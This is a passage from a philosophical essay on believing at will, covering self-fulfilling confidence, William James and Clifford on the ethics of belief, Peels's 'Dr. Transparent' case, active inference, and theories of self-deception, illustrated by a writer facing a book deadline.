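Vavova's main example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book and will very likely be late. He could take precautions, such as blocking the internet on his computer or finding a colleague to write alongside. Marušić wants him to consider how difficult the task will be rather than how likely he is to fail. But difficulty alone may not be reason enough to take precautions. If Vavova knows that she can move a heavy dresser by herself, she can reasonably decline to wait for help, even if moving it will be difficult. Procrastinate might likewise say that he values willpower and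 that finishing is up to him. He needs to hear that he will probably fail without the precautions. According to Vavova, Marušić grants that taking such precautions requires people to look at themselves as an observer would, but thinks that they need to do so only in some situations.

If Procrastinate takes the precautions, his record becomes a poorer guide to whether he will succeed, because he is doing something he hasn't done before. He may then have good grounds for confidence, in which case he isn't believing against the evidence. Vavova compares Marušić's view to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which the evidence goes through a long series of contraptions to produce the belief it would have produced directly.

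Vavova's reply looks right when we consider what the first runner would bet. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she runs the marathon. If she won't pay more than $30 for it, her sincere expectation is still 30%, and her resolution has only made her more determined. If she would pay $80, the resolution has raised her expectation, and she will lose $50 on average if her real chance is still 30%.

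The writer would gain little even if Marušić were right. By his own test, finishing by 1 March isn't up to her, because she could try every day and still be too slow. He does allow people to set some possibilities aside, as a couple at their wedding set aside the possibility that one will leave the other. She might likewise set aside a bad case of flu, but she can hardly set aside her usual pace, which is a large part of what makes her late. So his view would let her believe, at most, that she will keep writing until March.

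Marušić thinks she would achieve nothing by deciding only to try. If trying to quit smoking means refusing cigarettes even when you badly want one, you will probably fail at trying too. If it allows you to smoke whenever you really feel like it, you have hardly decided anything.

Ziska answers that trying always involves the possibility of failure, and that the effort someone puts into an attempt makes it serious. He imagines finding it easy to refuse cigarettes, so that he is 99% sure of turning down each one. His chance of turning down seventy in a row is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. It would be absurd to conclude that he can't seriously try to refuse them all. Ziska agrees with Marušić that people can sometimes rationally believe, without adequate evidence, that they will do what they intend, but he denies that they need this belief to act seriously.

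### Moving by predicting

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, seems to bring back the requirement that an agent expect success, but at a more basic level. Suppose the writer's hand is resting on her desk and she wants her coffee. According to active inference, her brain predicts the sensations she would have if her arm were already reaching for the cup. This prediction replaces the desire and the motor command that we would normally use to explain the movement. Because her arm is still at rest, the prediction is false and produces a prediction error. The brain removes the error by moving the arm until the sensations match the prediction, whereas in perception it would change the prediction to match the sensations.

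This works only if the prediction lasts long enough. If the brain immediately corrected it because the arm was still lying on the desk, the arm would never move. So if the theory is right, an agent needs false expectations to act at all, and it gets them because of what it wants.

Byrnes rejects this way of describing action. His example is a lizard that goes to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. We could say that the lizard learns from rewards that depend on its temperature, or that it implicitly "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks the second description only adds confusion.

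Byrnes's main objection, which Leventov quotes in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, is that correcting a prediction and changing the world are different learning problems. A writer can learn from the day's word count what she should have predicted, but not whether she should have started earlier, cut the scene or unplugged the telephone. Byrnes concludes that the two problems need different algorithms, even if one equation covers both.

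Leventov replies that brains may well use separate algorithms for the two jobs, but that we should still study how they work together. He compares them to the two neural networks in a generative adversarial network, which engineers train against each other and must understand as a pair. He also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that perceiving without acting would be pointless, and that people perceive the world in the way that is useful to them. Leventov adds that active inference is the more general theory, because learning from reward is a special case of it.

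The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory as a framework, but it concedes the distinction that matters for the writer. If separate processes correct her predictions and select her actions, her desire to finish can influence her actions without changing her forecast, even if one mathematical description covers both processes. Leventov is also unconvinced by the usual step from the free energy principle, the general framework behind active inference, to a theory of how agents pursue goals.

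### Are motor predictions beliefs?

Suppose that active inference is nevertheless right about reaching for a cup. The prediction that moves the writer's arm has few of the signs of belief. If asked where her hand was, she would say it was on the desk, and she would bet on it and not be surprised to see it there. She also doesn't infer from the prediction that she is about to spill coffee on her manuscript and should move it. The prediction concerns her muscles and joints, lasts for a moment, and has little effect on anything else she thinks.

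It also wouldn't help her with the book. A false prediction about her arm can work because moving the arm makes it true within a second. No movement she could make this afternoon would finish the book, so a prediction that it is finished would have to withstand two months of contrary evidence.

Some supporters of active inference extend the theory to distant goals. For Leventov, goals are just beliefs about the future. On this view, the writer who wants to finish by 1 March has a "belief" that she will. But she also gives herself a 20% chance, and she uses that estimate to decide whether to pay for a later slot at the printer. The theory has to represent both the belief and the estimate, because with the belief alone she would never see any need for the later slot.

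Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, distinguishes two versions of predictive processing, the wider family of theories to which active inference belongs. One version reduces beliefs and desires to one kind of state, and the other keeps them apart. He sees a dilemma, because the first version is simpler, but a complete explanation of agency has to recognise that beliefs and desires do different things. If we keep them apart, a writer's "prediction" that she will finish her book is actually a desire, and she can have it however unlikely she is to finish. If we merge them, we still need to explain how she can want the book finished while expecting it to be late, as writers very often do.

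### What starting is worth

None of these theories shows that the writer has to expect success before she can start. She also has a good reason to start. Suppose that finishing by 1 March is worth 100 to her, in whatever units she likes, that the work costs her 10, and that doing nothing is worth 0. With a 20% chance of finishing, the value of starting is:

0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

Starting is better than doing nothing, even though she will probably lose the 10 and not gain the 100. It is worthwhile if her chance of delivering on time is above 10%. Even if the 100 came only from the second contract, and she had a 70% chance of getting that contract after delivering on time, starting would be worth 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 4.

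Being able to give up makes long shots more attractive. Suppose that her chance of finishing is only 8%, so that committing herself to the whole effort would be worth 8 − 10 = −2. Suppose also that the first week accounts for 2 of that 10 and the rest for 8. There is a one in four chance that the first week goes well, and her chance of finishing is then 26%. Otherwise it is 2%, and she stops. If the week goes well, continuing is worth 26 − 8 = 18. Starting is therefore worth 18/4 − 2 = 2.5, so she can reasonably begin a plan that she wouldn't be willing to commit to in full.

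People often act on low odds. Someone who applies for twenty jobs, with an independent 5% chance of getting each, should expect each application to fail. Together, though, the applications give her a 64% chance of at least one offer. She would be foolish to wait until she felt confident about an application before sending it.

Suppose the writer inflated her estimate from 20% to 45%. Starting would seem to be worth 35 instead of 10, but she would start either way. Now suppose the work costs 30. At 20%, starting is worth −10, so she shouldn't start, but at 45% it would seem to be worth 15, so she would. If her chance of finishing stays at 20% whatever she believes, the extra confidence changes her decision only when it leads her to start something that isn't worth doing.

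## What if confidence raises the chance of success?

Those calculations assumed that the writer's chance of finishing is 20% whatever she believes, which may be false. If expecting to finish made her work longer and stop rewriting her first chapter, it would raise her chance of finishing, and a high expectation might be accurate because she held it.

William James described the best-known case of this kind. A climber in the Alps can escape his position only by a dangerous leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. Confidence would steady his feet and get him across, but if he mistrusts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted and trembling, jump in despair, and fall. James concludes that the climber should believe what he needs to believe, since he will be right either way but will survive only if he trusts himself.

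### The climber and the shipowner

James was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford. In one version of the story, the climber has just read Clifford's essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), feels it would be sinful to rely on an ability he has never tested, and falls. Clifford's rule, which Oya (2018) examines in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Clifford's example is a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea who stifles his serious doubts about the ship until he sincerely believes it is safe. Clifford thinks the owner is equally guilty whether the ship sinks or arrives, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had.

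Clifford's main worry is that believing things for bad reasons makes people habitually credulous, and that a credulous society stops testing what it hears. Oya finds this close to circular, since it condemns unjustified beliefs for leading to more unjustified beliefs. Clifford could have objected more simply that the shipowner's passengers may drown. Confidence improves the climber's jump, but the shipowner's trust doesn't make his hull any sounder, and it may even make the voyage more dangerous if it leads him to skip repairs.

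James didn't think people could believe whatever they liked. He admitted that nobody can feel certain that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), he defended letting our "passional nature" decide only when the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is what he called a genuine option. As Oya explains, such an option meets three conditions:

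- It is living, meaning that both alternatives strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is forced, meaning that suspending judgment has the same practical effect as choosing one of the alternatives.
- It is momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is hard to reverse.

The climber's choice meets all three conditions. He might make the leap or might not, he gains nothing by staying undecided on the ledge, and he won't get a second attempt. The writer's choice may meet them too, if indecision would slow her as much as doubt and she won't get another offer like it.

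James and Clifford disagree less than they seem to. Suppose the climber knows that climbers usually make leaps like this one if they are confident and fall if they doubt themselves. Once he is confident, he has good evidence that he will succeed, so he can stay confident without breaking Clifford's rule. But while he still doubts himself, he has good evidence that he will probably fall, so following the evidence won't make him confident.

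Oya argues that Clifford and James both assume people can sometimes decide what to believe, and that without this assumption there can be no rules for forming beliefs and James's defence of faith fails. This may be true of rules that tell people directly what to believe. But Oya also finds a second rule in Clifford's essay, that people should examine the evidence with the utmost patience and care before believing anything. Examining evidence is an action, and the shipowner could have called in a surveyor, so we can blame him for not doing so even if he couldn't choose what to believe about the hull.

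Many critics have read James as defending wishful thinking. His former student Dickinson Miller called his doctrine "the will to deceive" oneself. Koopman (2017), in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James*, replies that we should read James's essay alongside his earlier psychology, in which a person is a bundle of habits and the will is the effort it takes to change them. On this reading, James recommends that people who lack control over their situation work on themselves.

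Koopman's version of James is easier to defend, but it makes James's advice a form of indirect control. Someone can become a more confident climber by practising shorter leaps for a summer, but the man on the ledge has no time to practise. Even in James's story, he doesn't decide to be confident. Either hope or fear is stronger in him at the time, and nothing in the story shows how he could make hope the stronger one.

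### When only one expectation is accurate

A little mathematics helps to separate the cases in which confidence can sustain itself from those in which it can't. Let *b* be the probability that the writer gives to finishing by 1 March, and let *f*(*b*) be her real chance of finishing when she has that expectation. Her expectation is accurate when

*f*(*b*) = *b*

A value of *b* that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point of *f*. For the shipowner, *f* is flat or slopes downwards, since trusting the ship either has no effect on its safety or makes him careless. For the climber, *f* slopes upwards.

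Suppose, purely for illustration, that the writer's chance is

*f*(*b*) = 0.1 + 0.5*b*

Confidence raises her chance of finishing from 10% if she has none to 60% if she is certain. But the only value of *b* that equals 0.1 + 0.5*b* is 0.2, so 20% is still the only accurate expectation she can hold.

If she wakes up one morning 90% confident, her real chance of success is 0.1 + 0.45, or 55%. If she works this out, she lowers her expectation to 55%, but that reduces her chance to 37.5%. As she keeps lowering her expectation to match, her chance falls to about 29%, then 24%. Each revision halves the distance between her expectation and 20%, and after seven revisions she is within a percentage point of it. If she had started at 0%, the same reasoning would have raised her expectation to 10%, then 15%, and on towards 20%.

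She would have benefited from staying 90% confident. As before, finishing is worth 100 to her and the effort subtracts 10, so starting is worth 10 when her chance is 20% and 45 when it is 55%. She therefore has a strong practical reason to be more confident than the facts justify. But to stay that confident, she would have to overestimate her chance by 35 percentage points without noticing.

She might well not notice for a while. The revisions above assume that she knows how confidence affects her and keeps taking it into account. If she learns only from her weekly word counts, her evidence is as weak as the first-time author's, and she could remain overconfident for most of the winter. She would then benefit from a mistake she hadn't chosen to make. A writer who knew exactly how much overconfidence helped her would find it harder to stay overconfident.

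The same mistake could also cost her money. She can pay $200 for the right to move her slot at the printer, and a late book would otherwise cost her $2,000. If she is 95% confident of finishing on time, she expects being late to cost her $100 on average, so she doesn't pay. Her real chance of finishing on time is 57.5%, so the average cost is $850. Her confidence has made her more likely to finish, but it has also led her to turn down protection worth $650 more than its price. Ideally she would be confident while working and accurate when deciding whether to pay, but she can't be both with a single expectation.

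### When two expectations are accurate

Now suppose that confidence helps the writer only once it reaches 60%. Below that level, she keeps checking whether she should give up, and her chance of finishing is 20%. At 60% or above, she stops checking and gets on with the book, and her chance is 70%. She would therefore be right to expect either a 20% or a 70% chance of finishing. James's climber is an extreme version of this case, in which the two accurate expectations are close to 0% and 100%.

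Suppose a friend's encouragement raises her expectation to 65%. In the first example, her expectation would have fallen back to 20% once she thought about it. Here, she works out that someone with an expectation of 65% has a 70% chance, so she raises hers a little further and it stays there. Even if she later learns that her friend encourages everybody and knows nothing about her book, she could still reason that she is now confident and working well, and that this is enough to give her a 70% chance. Winters raised this possibility against Williams.

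But nobody has encouraged her yet, and she starts out 20% confident that she will succeed. She can see that 70% confidence would be just as accurate and much better for her. Can she adopt it simply by choosing to?

She faces an obstacle even in this favourable case. To expect success with a probability of at least 60%, she has to be fairly sure that she will be confident. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to end up confident or doubtful. Her overall chance of finishing then seems to be

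0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

This is below 60%, so she isn't confident, and her chance is 20%. She would need to be at least 80% sure of becoming confident for her overall expectation to reach 60%. Uncertainty about whether she will be confident therefore tends to leave her without confidence and with the lower chance of success.

A person with an unusual history might get past this. Suppose that telling herself to be confident has made her confident nine times out of ten. If she tells herself to be confident about the book, she can expect to become confident with probability 0.9. Her overall estimate of the book's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, which is enough. But like Feldman with his office lights, she would be treating her decision as evidence, so she wouldn't be believing at will in the strict sense. A writer who has usually failed to talk herself into confidence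 can't use this method, however good her reasons for wanting it to work.

Desire may still influence which expectation the writer forms. In Byrnes's account, valence selects among the thoughts that the world model allows, and here the world model allows two expectations. If she hasn't yet formed a view about the book, the more attractive expectation may be the one that occurs to her and stays. Her wish would have helped produce it, but it wouldn't be wishful thinking as defined earlier, because once she expects a 70% chance of finishing, her evidence supports that figure. She would still have been lucky to settle on it. If she had already settled on 20%, her world model would keep predicting, correctly, that people with her expectation usually fail.

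### Ten dollars for believing

Some philosophers, including Rik Peels (2015) in *Believing at Will Is Possible*, argue that cases where either belief would be accurate if you held it show that believing at will is possible. In Peels's main example, which Cormick and Edelszten (2023) discuss in *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?*, Dr. Transparent has a reliable mind-reading machine. He promises to pay $10 to anyone who comes to his laboratory and believes that he will pay them $10. A less outlandish version replaces Dr. Transparent with a trusting friend who pays if you sincerely report the belief.

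Suppose a visitor to Dr. Transparent's laboratory knows that she will get $10 if she believes she will, and that she won't get it otherwise. Peels thinks she can therefore choose whether to believe it. She has a practical reason to believe it, since she would like the $10. She can also remember choosing the belief and still hold it, because once she believes she will get the money, she has excellent evidence that Dr. Transparent will pay.

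The example avoids Williams's objection, because the visitor cares about the truth and knows that whichever belief she chooses will be true. Cormick and Edelszten list eight conditions that philosophers have placed on believing at will, and say that Peels accepts all but the one that requires a person to ignore the truth. He accepts, for example, Hieronymi's condition that the person settles whether something is true by settling whether it is worth believing.

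Peels also distinguishes his case from Feldman's, in which changing the lights changes the evidence. Dr. Transparent's visitor has the same evidence before and after she chooses. The difference matters because if she needed new evidence first, she would have only indirect control over her belief.

It is hard to see how the visitor could form the belief in the first place. Paul Grice had already raised this problem for beliefs that make themselves true. Before she believes that she will be paid, she has no evidence that she will be, and she can't get that evidence without already having the belief. We might even conclude that she should expect to leave with nothing, because Dr. Transparent pays only people who believe they will be paid, and she doesn't yet believe it.

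The philosopher Gregory Antill thinks this last step goes too far, because it treats what she believed when she walked in as determining what she will believe once she has thought about it. On his account, she has to find out whether she believes she will be paid in order to find out whether she will be. But from her own point of view, as Buckareff also argued, asking whether she believes it is the same as asking whether she will be paid, so she is back where she started. Her evidence doesn't settle whether she should believe or disbelieve it, and she can keep going round without reaching an answer.

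Antill also rejects the idea that the visitor may believe either that she will be paid or that she won't. As Cormick and Edelszten report his objection, she would need evidence for both, and they can't both be true. She knows only that whichever belief she forms will be true, which doesn't tell her whether she will be paid. She is like a student whose teacher promises to mark any answer to the last question as correct. The student can write whatever he likes, because writing is an action, but he still doesn't know the answer. Likewise, the visitor can say "He will pay me" as often as she likes and still not expect the money.

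Cormick and Edelszten criticise Peels in another way. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the visitor's knowledge of Dr. Transparent's promise justifies either belief in advance. They compare her just before and just after she supposedly acquires the belief. She has the same justification at both times, and it is just as compatible with not being paid. They ask what it means to say she has a new belief if nothing has changed from her point of view.

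Someone who holds that beliefs are dispositions can answer this objection. Before the change, the visitor would have paid perhaps $5 for the right to Dr. Transparent's $10. Afterwards she would pay $9.50, and she would be surprised to leave with nothing. These differences are real, and the machine could presumably detect them, so it does mean something to say that she has acquired a belief. But the objection is still awkward for Peels, because his visitor has noticed nothing that would make her more willing to pay. If her willingness rises anyway, it is unclear why we should say that she chose the belief rather than that it just happened to her.

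The same seems to be true of the writer. In the second example, her world model allows her to expect success with probability 0.7, so Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out that expectation. It doesn't follow that she can adopt it by deciding to. She still has to do something to raise her confidence, such as looking for encouragement or ringing the friend who always provides it. Wanting the better outcome gives her a reason to do this, and in this example a brief boost could have a lasting effect.

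### How often does confidence help?

James says that the climber's case belongs to an enormous class. Peels says that cases like Dr. Transparent's hardly ever occur in real life, if they occur at all. Both may be right, because a belief rarely guarantees its own truth, but confidence probably often makes some difference to how well people do things. That difference only gives *f* a slope. For there to be a second accurate expectation, *f* also has to rise faster than *b* over some range. It does in the second example, where it jumps from 20% to 70% at a single point, but not in the first, where it rises by only half a percentage point for every point of confidence.

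The chance of making a dangerous leap may well rise steeply with confidence, since a moment's hesitation can ruin the leap and the climber can't correct a bad take-off. A steep rise is less likely for writing a book, because the writer has about sixty days to work and loses only one if her nerve fails that day. Confidence may also affect how long she works more than how well or how fast she writes. If so, it would help her only to the extent that she works too few hours.

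Everyday experience makes the effect of confidence look bigger than it is. Suppose that 50 experienced authors are confident and have a 60% chance of meeting their deadlines, while 50 beginners are doubtful and have a 20% chance, and that confidence doesn't change anyone's chance. The confident authors will meet their deadlines three times as often as the doubtful ones, because experience has made them both confident and reliable. A beginner who noticed this pattern and somehow became as confident as the experienced authors would still have a 20% chance.

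To find out what confidence itself does, researchers would have to change it without changing anything else. They might give some people flattering scores on a practice test and others discouraging ones, regardless of how well they did, then compare the groups on a real task. Even this would show only the effect of confidence that comes from a false score and lasts for the length of the task. The result may not apply to a writer who has to stay confident for months.

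Confidence can also reduce a person's chance of success. A writer who feels sure of finishing may take Friday off, while a worried one may cancel her holiday. Suppose her chance of finishing is 0.6 − 0.5*b*, where *b* is her confidence that she will finish. The only accurate expectation is then 40%. If she were 90% confident, her chance would be 15%, and if she were 10% confident, it would be 55%. She would have a practical reason to be gloomier than the facts justify, but she would find this no easier than making herself overconfident. On seeing that her gloom gave her a 55% chance, she would cheer up and work less, and her confidence and her chance would both move towards 40%.

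The effect of confidence may even change during one project. Confidence may help the writer start, but halfway through it may lead her to think she has time to spare. A single curve relating confidence to success over the whole winter would hide this change, and so would a comparison between confident and doubtful authors. The more confident authors might do better as a group even if each worked less hard in the weeks when she felt surest of finishing.

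Confidence may also help through something other than a high estimate of the chance of success. The climber needs steady legs, and he might have them because he expects to get across, because he is looking at the far ledge instead of the drop, or because he isn't afraid. James himself attributes the result to the emotions of hope and fear. If performance depends mainly on visceral expectation, the kind that prepares the body, then the writer's performance depends less on the estimate than the first example suggested.

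To see why, let *v* stand for how calm and hopeful she feels at her desk, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that her chance is 0.1 + 0.5*v*. If she can keep *v* at 0.9, her chance is 55%. She can then correctly forecast 55% and pay for the later slot at the printer. Her forecast won't fall any further, because her chance no longer depends on it. She can influence how she feels by what she thinks about, by sleeping properly, or by working in a room where things have gone well before. This plan will fail to the extent that her feelings follow her forecast, as they often do, since it is hard to feel 90% hopeful about a book while giving it a 55% chance. But a person can dread a flight that she knows to be safe, and some writers may be able to feel more hopeful about a book than their forecast warrants.

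## How does self-deception happen if belief cannot be chosen?

Self-deceivers make inaccurate forecasts, usually in the direction they would like, and often despite having good evidence against them. Hope doesn't require this error, since a writer who feels very hopeful about her book may still accurately give it a 55% chance of success. If people can't adopt a belief by deciding to, we need to explain how they so often end up believing what they want to believe.

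Self-deception looks especially hard to explain if it is like lying to someone else. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, describes two puzzles that come from this comparison. A dealer who sells a wreck as a sound car knows that it is a wreck, while his customer believes that it is sound. If the writer deceives herself in the same way, she has to be both dealer and customer, so she must believe both that she will miss her 1 March deadline and that she won't. Mele calls this the static puzzle. The dynamic puzzle is how she could get into such a state. The dealer would fail if his customer knew what he was doing, and the writer can hardly avoid knowing what she is doing herself.

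### A divided mind or a forgotten plan

Intentionalists, who think self-deceivers mean to deceive themselves, try to separate the deceiver from the deceived, and one way is to divide the mind. Perhaps part of the writer knows her record and keeps it from the part that makes plans and talks to her friends. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) contrasts this kind of view, on which part of the self actively manipulates information, with an influential "deflationary" view, on which self-deception is just motivated bias in judgement.

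Dividing the mind removes both puzzles, but the hidden part needs beliefs, a goal and a strategy of its own, so it starts to look like a second person. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested a less dramatic division at a colloquium covered by the Stanford University News Service. He compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't pass on everything the production department needs to know. The production department can then make bad decisions even though nobody tried to mislead it.

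The deceiver and the deceived can also be the same person at different times. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false, but he counts on forgetting. Weeks later, having forgotten the trick, he reads the entry and believes it. He never holds the two contradictory beliefs at once.

Mele agrees that Ike has deceived himself intentionally, but points out that people rarely do anything like this. Someone who refuses to believe that their spouse is having an affair, or that their child is using drugs, hasn't planted false evidence and waited to forget about it. Such cases could be intentional only if the intention were hidden from the person who has it. Mele thinks hidden intentions are possible, but sees no good evidence that they are involved in ordinary self-deception.

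### Bias without a plan

Mele's own answer is to give up the comparison with lying. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is simply to cause them to believe something false. Mele once told his son that his keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing that they were, and so deceived him without knowing the truth or meaning any harm. He proposes four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

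- The belief is false.
- She treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a motivationally biased way.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
- The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.

She can meet all four conditions without first believing the truth and without intending to deceive herself. Mele doesn't require the fourth. If someone searches so selectively that the evidence she ends up with favours the false belief, he would still say she has deceived herself.

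His examples show how desire can affect the way people treat evidence. After a journal rejects Don's article, he decides that the referees misunderstood a complex point, and only weeks later sees that they were right. Sid is very fond of Roz, who won't go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. He concludes that she is playing hard to get. Ann finds her attention shifting whenever she starts to think about whether her husband is having an affair. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her philosophical views scours the texts for support and misses rather obvious passages that count against her interpretation.

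None of these people needs to direct the process, because human thinking has biases that work without any motive. People tend to think that many more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because it is easier to search for words by their first letter. They also look for examples that fit a hypothesis more often than for examples that don't. Wanting a hypothesis to be true can trigger these biases by bringing it to mind first and making the evidence for it more vivid.

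The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, because otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. But people can find evidence unpleasant, and so have a reason to treat it unfairly, before they have weighed it. For example, Ann may dislike thinking about her husband's late nights without having concluded that they outweigh his years of devotion.

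Mele also discusses William Talbott's argument that bias alone can't explain why people deceive themselves on some occasions and not on others. Before Don submitted his article, he may have wanted it to be ready just as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, and his evidence may have been no better, yet he worked on it for another week. On Talbott's view, Don must have decided, without realising it, to deceive himself about the referees but not about whether the article was ready. Mele replies that something must explain why Don made this decision only once, and that the same thing might directly explain why he was biased only once. Perhaps Don strongly wanted to avoid sending out an unfinished paper, but didn't much mind being wrong about the referees. This seems right, and it means we don't need to suppose that Don made an unconscious decision to deceive himself.

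The static puzzle is also less troubling if belief comes in degrees. Mele suggests that people who insist their spouse is faithful, yet act as if they suspect an affair, may believe in their spouse while thinking there is a significant chance they are wrong. They need not hold two contradictory beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure that her husband is faithful thinks there is a 30% chance he isn't, which is enough reason to look at his phone. Likewise, a writer who says she will finish but drafts an apology to her editor may simply be 60% confident that she will.

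Some self-deception involves deliberate acts. In another of Mele's examples, Beth is a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She chooses to linger over photographs of the two of them playing, and turns her mind away from the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. Eventually she believes, falsely, that he cared more for her than for anyone else. She chose where to direct her attention because it comforted her, but she didn't choose the belief and needn't have been trying to acquire it.

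### Choosing what the world model learns from

Beth used what Byrnes, in *Valence & Beliefs*, calls a loophole in the brain's defences against wishful thinking. Desire trains the world model only indirectly. It influences what a person reads, whom they talk to, where they go and what they pay attention to, and the world model learns from the resulting data.

In Byrnes's example, a person who wants to believe that socialists are violent uses the loophole on purpose. Suppose this person starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the claim, and that a news story about a violent socialist, met by chance, is 1.2 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Fifty independent stories would multiply the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, making them 91 to 1 in favour. But this person searched for the stories, and a search would probably find fifty of them even if socialists were unusually peaceful,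 so together they should hardly change the odds.

This explains why Byrnes's recipe includes not thinking too hard about what one is doing. Unlike Ike, who had to forget his false entry, the person doesn't have to forget the search. They only have to let each story affect them as though they had found it by accident, which is easy when the story is vivid.

Byrnes's footnote about sketchy evidence suggests that the person may not even need fifty stories. It may be enough to think that socialists are bad in other ways, or that somebody once said they were violent. Finding such evidence might take only a few seconds, and from outside it could look just like believing at will. But the need for some evidence still limits what the person can believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda similarly argued that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable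 to them. A first-time author can find a justification for 60%, but a person at a desk can't find even sketchy evidence that they are underwater.

Pascal's advice to people who wanted faith uses the same loophole. His wager is meant to show that believing in God is the better bet, but he imagines a reader who accepts the argument and still can't believe. Pascal tells him to behave as if he believed, taking holy water and having masses said, as others in his position have done, rather than giving him more proofs or telling him to try harder. A reader who does this for a year will have spent it among believers, hearing their reasons and sharing their habits, and all of this will have changed his world model.

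Pascal would deny that this is self-deception, because he thinks God exists and the reader's passions prevent him from believing. Attending Mass corrects a bias if Pascal is right and creates one if he is wrong. The method's success doesn't show which has happened, because it would work about as well for a believer who wanted to become an atheist and moved in with atheists.

Most people who use the loophole don't plan to. Suppose someone holds a political view and would hate to doubt it, perhaps because their friends would think less of them or because they would have to rethink everything connected with it. They have learned that taking a good opposing argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt. Byrnes points out that people are good at planning ahead, so the unpleasantness of doubting makes even the first step, opening a book that contains the argument, unappealing. The person may not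 read it even if they sincerely wish they were the kind of person who would.

This gives an answer to the dynamic puzzle. A person can protect a false belief for years without knowing that it is false or having a strategy for keeping it. It is enough that some evidence is less pleasant to look at than the rest. Byrnes suspects that any practical design for an agent that can direct its own thinking, including an artificial one, would share this weakness to some extent.

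### Why flaws in a plan go unsought

People deceive themselves about plans mostly through what they search for. The pleasant thought of an open coconut kept Byrnes looking for a way to open it. But if he has designed a widget and tries to think of reasons it might fail, he has to keep the thought "and then the widget will fail" in mind throughout the search. That thought is embarrassing and implies a lot of work, so he is inclined to avoid the search or to give it up at the slightest excuse.

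Byrnes assumes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. Suppose that going through the details of a schedule has a valence of −1 because it is a little tedious. If the writer is looking for ways to finish by 1 March, and finishing has a valence of +5, the total is +4 and she keeps looking. If she is looking for ways she might be late, and being late has a valence of −5, the total is −6 and she soon stops and does something else.

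An agent can greatly overestimate her plan's chance of success if she stops looking for problems too early. Suppose the plan could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance of happening. Its real chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If she thinks of only three of them before she stops looking, the chance seems to be 0.9³, or about 73%. She has judged those three dangers accurately and hasn't decided to expect anything. If someone told her about the other seven, she might well lower her estimate at once.

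This is why organisations use red teams, whose job is to find ways for a plan to fail. Byrnes notes that the red team often consists of people who did not make the plan. They want to find flaws, so they enjoy the search that the planners found unpleasant.

Byrnes concedes that anxious rumination is an exception to his claim that the appeal of the answer drives the search. For example, a parent imagines one disaster after another when a child misses a curfew. A parent who had argued against letting the child out might secretly want to be proved right, but Byrnes thinks this is rare. He thinks anxiety captures attention involuntarily, much as an itch does. Anxiety may therefore help some people find flaws in their plans, though Byrnes doesn't recommend it as a strategy.

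The exception seems larger than Byrnes suggests. Many people worry about deadlines, and a worried writer may think of all ten dangers and several that don't exist. But worry doesn't always lead people to investigate. The same writer might lie awake imagining her editor's anger and never count the chapters she has left.

### Unopened letters from the tax office

Alexander's explanation of motivated reasoning also depends on actions that affect what people find out. His example of a traveller to Lion Country showed why reward should train plans but not vision. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, he adds that some actions resemble both planning and vision. If you see a big yellowish blob out of the corner of your eye, turning your head is a behaviour that may well have an unpleasant result, but it is also how you find out whether the blob is a lion.

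People who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often dread opening the program that would show whether they are, and their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that taxes are such a novel problem that the brain handles them partly with regions that learn from reward. If it used only those regions, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter could change their minds. Even if those regions did only 5% of the processing, people might still learn not to check.

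Alexander thinks politics may be similar. When people find out whether a favourite policy worked, they make many choices like turning one's head, such as which sources to check and how closely to read them. They also decide how far to change their minds in response to each awkward fact, and whether to make excuses for it. Byrnes's loophole requires only that reward influence what people do and attend to. Alexander goes further by suggesting that reward may also influence how they respond to evidence they have already seen.

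He gives no direct evidence for this further step, and his best anecdote can be explained without it. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, he describes visiting friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He was on a diet and knew he would eat any brownies he saw, but he didn't want to miss them. So he glanced at the edge of the counter, avoiding the part where brownies were most likely to be.

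The commenters offer simpler explanations of why people notice lions but ignore tax letters. One suggests that some brain regions involved in vision get a separate reward for noticing anything scary or exciting, whereas opening an email depends on the ordinary reward for things going well. Another thinks that people's learning works properly and that they leave tax letters unopened because they hate opening them. If so, they are avoiding pain, and their mistaken beliefs about their taxes are a side effect.

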